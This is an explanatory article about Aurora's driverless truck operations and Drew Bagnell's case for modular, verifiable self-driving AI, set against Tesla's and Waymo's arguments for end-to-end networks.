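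The company kept calling these trips driverless, meaning that the system did all of the driving. It still used an observer a year later. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated May 6, presented operating "without a partner-requested observer" as something the next fleet would make possible.

Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported that the company's system passed 100,000 driverless miles in early October 2025. That month Aurora also opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. The system passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

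The latest specific count is 440,000 miles as of June 2026, which Paxton reports secondhand. He describes these only as miles driven with autonomous vehicles, but the number fits Aurora's earlier counts of driverless miles. If it belongs with them, the trucks added roughly 45,000 miles a month between October and January and somewhat under 40,000 a month after that. The dates are too imprecise for that difference to mean much, but the counts show no sign of acceleration in the first half of 2026. Most of the 440,000 miles were probably driven with an observer on board.

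Aurora reports no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver in its driverless operations. This is the company's own judgment of fault, and the wording does not rule out collisions that other drivers caused. The sample is also small. A system that averaged one such collision every 147,000 miles would still have about a 5 percent chance of covering 440,000 miles without any, so a clean record of that length is good evidence only against higher rates. Human truck drivers have serious crashes far less often than that, and it would take many millions of miles to show that the system does better.

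On July 22, 2026, Aurora launched its second generation of driverless trucks, which are built on International's LT Series instead of Paccar's vehicles and run with nobody behind the wheel. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that they started on the Dallas to Houston route and that Aurora's network had 10 driverless routes by then. The new hardware is meant to last a million miles and cost at most half as much as the old.

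The size of the fleet is less certain than the mileage. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) put it at five trucks in October 2025, when Urmson expected ten by the end of that year. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Aurora (2026) said its target was 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year, and that customers had already claimed all of that capacity.

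Whether Aurora meets the target depends largely on Roush, which fits the equipment to the trucks. Aurora expected Roush to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October 2026. At that rate, Roush would equip about 250 trucks in three months, enough to meet the target but with little room for delay. Demand extends beyond 2026. The carrier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks that run on Aurora's system, according to Paxton, and Volvo's self-driving unit plans to begin driverless runs with it in the first quarter of 2027.

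In August 2026, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. The state requires companies to test with a driver on board first. Days before the permits were issued, the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### Bagnell's present roles

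Anderson resigned from his job at Aurora on June 1, 2025, about a month after the driverless launch, and left the board on August 31, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026). As far as the public record shows, the other two founders, Urmson and Bagnell, are still there.

Bagnell is most likely still Aurora's chief scientist, though the record is slightly ambiguous. Aurora's investor page listed him in that post in January 2026. The proxy statement the company filed in April doesn't include him among its executive officers as of March 23, who were Urmson (chief executive), Ossa Fisher (president), David Maday (chief financial officer) and Shelley Webb (chief legal officer). His absence is weak evidence of a change, because "executive officer" is a legal category for the people who run a company or make its policy, and a chief scientist can fall outside it.

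In July 2026, the *Faculty* page of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute still listed Bagnell as a consulting professor. According to Aurora's investor page, the appointment extends to the Machine Learning Department.

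## His argument for self-driving AI that can be checked, and the case against it

Bagnell set out his view of self-driving AI in two posts on Aurora's site in July 2024. *AI Transparency* explains how engineers can find and fix faults inside a system that learns. *AI Alignment*, posted nine days later, describes how that system chooses a path. Both defend what Aurora calls Verifiable AI, which combines learned driving behavior with internal predictions that engineers can test and with invariants, conditions that must always hold, such as staying on the roadway.

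Aurora doesn't try to code all of a truck's behavior by hand. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of changing lanes into a small gap. The right decision depends on factors such as whether another driver is slowing to make room and how close the exit is, and no simple set of rules covers that.

### How the truck chooses a path

The Aurora Driver generates many possible paths, which Bagnell calls proposals, and leaves out any that a truck could not follow with its steering, throttle and brakes. It scores the rest, starts to follow the best one, and repeats this with new sensor data many times a second.

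The scores come mainly from expert human driving. Aurora fits a reward function to that driving with the maximum entropy method from Bagnell's faculty years, and he also credits LEARCH. When experts have never faced a situation, or their driving reveals too little, Aurora's staff label simulated drives instead. The invariants also apply at the scoring stage, as does a rule that the truck may not avoid one collision by causing another.

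Suppose a stopped car blocks part of the truck's lane on a highway, and three paths remain (the numbers are invented):

| Path | Invariant | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the car on the grass | Broken: leaves the roadway | −0.5 |
| Move into the left lane | Kept | −1 |
| Brake to a stop | Kept | −3 |

The learned reward alone would send the truck over the grass, perhaps because a few drivers in the data did that without harm. The invariant rules that path out. Of the other two, moving left has a probability of 88 percent under the maximum entropy formula and braking 12 percent, so the truck starts to move left. If a car then speeds up in the left lane, the reward for moving left might drop to −5 in the next round, and the truck would brake.

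Bagnell thinks invariants matter most in very rare situations, such as a car coming the wrong way down an interstate. Data are scarcest there, and even expert drivers may make mistakes because they have never faced such a situation. He also points out that engineers can't write a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" unless the system has a meaningful internal representation of the roadway.

### Language models, preferences and AI risk

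Bagnell compares each proposal to a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. The traffic scene and the truck's earlier decisions serve as the prompt. In both cases a learned model assigns a probability to every option, and under the maximum entropy model a probability is equivalent to a reward. The comparison is loose in that a token is a small piece of text that stays in the answer, while a proposal is a whole path, and the truck drives only the first fraction of a second before choosing again.

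He also claims that learning rewards from preferences began in robot navigation, with a method that learned a reward function and then used it to plan robots' paths over terrain. In preference learning, people say which of two options is better, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. Developers of language models do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

His faculty research partly supports this claim. In 2006, maximum margin planning treated the expert's route as preferable to the planner's. But the experts demonstrated routes rather than choosing between two, and Bagnell names no paper in which experts made such choices. His claim to priority is therefore unconfirmed. Equating the method with RLHF also stretches the term, because RLHF normally uses the reward to retrain a model, not to plan a route.

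By "alignment" Bagnell means making an AI system do what people want. In his two posts he doesn't discuss wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of it, or how governments should regulate it, though he may have spoken about these subjects elsewhere. On oversight, he says only that partners, regulators and the public should demand a rigorous analysis showing that a problem is resolved. The remark in Aurora's series about a hypothetical AI taking over the world is Urmson's. He says this is what the news usually means by alignment, and calls most actual work on the subject "much more mundane".

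### Checking the parts separately

To explain transparency, Bagnell imagines a self-driving vehicle that fails to move at a green light. If one undivided network made the decision, he argues, engineers can only look for more training data, retrain the network and hope that this fixes the problem. In Aurora's design, they can check the internal predictions to see whether the system missed the light, misread its color or wrongly predicted that an approaching car would run its own red light. If all the predictions were right, the error was in the choice of action.

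Suppose the wrong prediction about the other car was the cause. The engineers then collect more examples of cars approaching red lights, retrain the part that makes that prediction, and test it on its own. They know which part failed, but not necessarily why. Bagnell accepts this limit in a footnote, comparing the system to a person who can say "I thought the light was red" but not why they thought so.

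He claims that verifying the system this way requires "exponentially smaller quantities of data". Suppose five factors affect whether a camera reads a light correctly, including the height of the sun and the dirt on the lens, and each has ten possible values. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, but only 5 × 10 = 50 cases if engineers can check each factor separately. Adding a sixth such factor raises the number of combinations to a million and the number of separate cases to 60.

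The number of tests falls by less when the factors interact. A camera may work well in low sun or with a dirty lens, but fail with both. Covering every pair of values takes up to 1,000 tests (ten pairs of factors with 100 combinations each), and covering every set of three takes up to 10,000. If a fault can depend on all five factors at once, the number of tests doesn't fall at all.

Parts can also pass their own tests but fail together, as with the learned cost function that suited Crusher's long-range planner but not the whole vehicle. So engineers still have to test the whole truck, and the number of miles they need depends mainly on how rare failures have to be, whichever design they use.

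Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, gave a formal version of the exponential saving. They worked at Mobileye, which builds its driving systems from separate parts. Their argument applies to accidents that happen only if several things go wrong at once. If $z_1, \dots, z_T$ are those failures, then

$$P(\text{all fail}) \le c^T \, P(z_1)\,P(z_2)\cdots P(z_T)$$

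Here $c$ is an upper limit on the factor by which one failure becomes more likely once the others have happened. If the failures are independent, $c$ is 1. For example, if a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million. Engineers can establish each separate rate with a few thousand examples, but measuring the combined rate directly would take a few million.

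But if heavy rain affects both sensors, the radar might miss half of the vehicles that the camera misses. Both then miss one vehicle in 2,000, and $c$ is 500. Measuring $c$ also takes a lot of data, because engineers need a few thousand camera failures, and so a few million examples, to show that the radar misses only one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the camera misses. They can use fewer examples only if they assume that the failures are nearly independent, and they have to justify that assumption some other way. The result also applies only to parts that back each other up. In Bagnell's green-light example, any single wrong prediction can hold up the truck, so the error rates roughly add instead of multiplying.

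His claim is therefore sound for testing tasks like reading a traffic light, which shouldn't depend on most of what is happening nearby, but it is much weaker for proving that a whole truck is safe.

### The case for one network

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, makes the opposite case. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), he said that Tesla used to build its system from modules because they were easier to debug. It stopped partly because the interface between perception and planning can be "very lossy and lose critical information". Whoever designs that interface has to decide in advance what information the planner will need.

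He showed a highway drive in which the car ahead spun out, hit a barrier and bounced back toward the Tesla's lane. The Tesla had begun braking while the other car was still moving away from its path. A planner that received only the other car's position and speed could easily have classified that movement as a lane change.

His other reason was that human values are hard to write as code. In his example, a large puddle covers the lane, and the car can drive through it or enter the oncoming lane. Entering the oncoming lane is usually a bad idea, but here the road ahead is visibly empty and a person would go around the puddle. Elluswamy (2026) repeated the example in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* and said of modular systems that "the overall ceiling is quite low", even if they are easier to debug.

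This view draws on what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, the idea that general methods that can use more data and computing power tend to overtake hand-designed ones. Elluswamy argues that end-to-end driving follows that lesson, in a post that qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. The startup Wayve also bet on the end-to-end approach. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, was convinced that one large network would outperform modular, hand-coded systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

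The puddle is a better argument against hand-written costs than against Aurora, because a reward learned from drivers could also favor going around it, as long as no invariant forbids that. The loss of information is a more serious objection. Bagnell partly answers it in the same footnote, where he allows internal predictions to be "implicit embeddings" (lists of learned numbers), provided they capture the same meaningful facts. These lists can carry much more detail than a position and a speed, but they are harder to check, and he doesn't explain how engineers would test the extra detail.

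He also answers from experience, writing that Aurora has "built, fielded, and extensively tested" fully end-to-end systems and that what it learned helped shape the Aurora Driver. The post gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how good those systems were or how they failed. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, reports a similar experience. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favor Waymo. The same caution applies to Aurora and Tesla, since each sells the design it defends.

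### Designs that combine both

Part of the disagreement is over what "end-to-end" means. Bagnell criticizes the use of a network with no meaningful internal divisions, which is one meaning of the term. It can also mean a training method that uses errors in the final driving decision to correct every earlier stage, including the processing of sensor data. Bagnell acknowledges that a system with separate parts can be trained this way too.

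According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its model trains end to end and passes learned numbers between components, but it also produces explicit objects and road features. A separate layer on the car checks each path the model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a long shift from many small models to a few large ones, and says this layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic law. The layer itself uses AI, so somebody has to verify it too.

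Urmson predicted in 2024 that systems sold as end-to-end would not be so in practice. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* offers some support, pointing out a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram. It also quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who says there is no consensus yet on whether a system should have one component or several. The companies' designs have been converging from both sides, and Waymo's move to fewer, larger models is a concession to the end-to-end camp.

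### Can engineers check a single network?

Elluswamy denies that a single network has to be a black box. Tesla's network also produces descriptions of vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, and can explain a decision in words. If the car does something wrong, engineers look through these outputs for the mistake, much as Bagnell's engineers do in the green-light example.

But a side output can be correct while the driving command depends on something else. Elluswamy himself calls everything except the control commands auxiliary. In Bagnell's design, the truck uses the predictions to decide what to do, so engineers can learn more about why it acted as it did by checking them.

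Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, looked for predictions inside networks that had no separate parts for prediction and planning. They trained driving policies by imitation and by reinforcement learning, then used simple classifiers to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the networks' internal numbers. Policies that drove well overall often failed to form these predictions in time when a collision was close. Some drove worse after the researchers removed other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a network, the planned path they read from it usually became safer.

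These results support both sides. Engineers can find meaningful predictions in such a network, and the predictions influence its plans. But driving scores were good despite serious errors, which is why Bagnell wants to check predictions directly. The policies received lists of vehicles and road features, not camera images, so interpreting a network like Tesla's is probably harder.

### Should engineers write the rules?

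Urmson argues that a system shouldn't have to learn traffic laws from examples when engineers can encode them. People often roll through stop signs, and a program that copies them will too. He thinks companies that rely on pure end-to-end learning will end up adding improvised code for one such problem after another.

Elluswamy answers that driving consists largely of small conflicts between values. He calls them "mini-trolley problems" in a post that Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports, and says that robots can learn the right values from human data. A firm rule can go wrong in such a conflict. For example, a rule that a truck must always stop at a red light needs an exception for when a police officer waves it through, and someone has to foresee that exception.

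Most of the evidence on this point comes from examples the companies chose themselves. These examples suggest that written rules work best where the law is clear and relevant data are rare, and that learning works best for trade-offs such as the puddle. Aurora already divides the job roughly this way, so the open question is how many rules can be absolute.

### Does structure limit performance?

Bagnell argues that nearly all useful learning systems have needed some built-in structure, and he expects structure to let Aurora train and test with far less data. He concedes that a general learner with unlimited data and computing power wouldn't need it. By his reasoning, a single network might still prove better eventually, and the dispute is over how much data that would take.

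Scaling studies offer some evidence. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing power in training, fewer simulated drives ended in a collision or made much more or less progress than a human driver. The models received hand-chosen features such as positions, speeds and the state of traffic lights, so a fixed interface didn't prevent gains from scale. But prediction error showed signs of leveling off, and the researchers suspected that information lost at the interface might be part of the reason. At each step in the simulation, the program sampled 128 paths and selected one, which is close in form to Bagnell's design.

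In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA trained a simple end-to-end model on up to 8,192 hours of camera data. Its predictions of the human driver's path kept improving with more data, but the researchers estimated that a further 5 percent gain would take about 273,000 more hours. In simulated highway driving, the model stopped improving beyond 256 hours of training data, and the car still left the road about once per kilometer. The researchers blamed this partly on situations that the training data didn't cover and suggested DAgger, the method that Bagnell developed with Ross and Gordon, as one remedy. The model was small and had no memory of earlier images, so its failure is weak evidence of what Tesla's much larger system can do.

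Neither study trained both designs on the same data, which would be a much better test. The companies' safety records can't replace that test. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles. Elluswamy says driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving manually, but for most of the miles driven with the software, a person at the wheel could step in. Waymo also uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, and Aurora's trucks mostly drive on highways. Any of these differences could affect the crash rates as much as the choice between one network and several parts.
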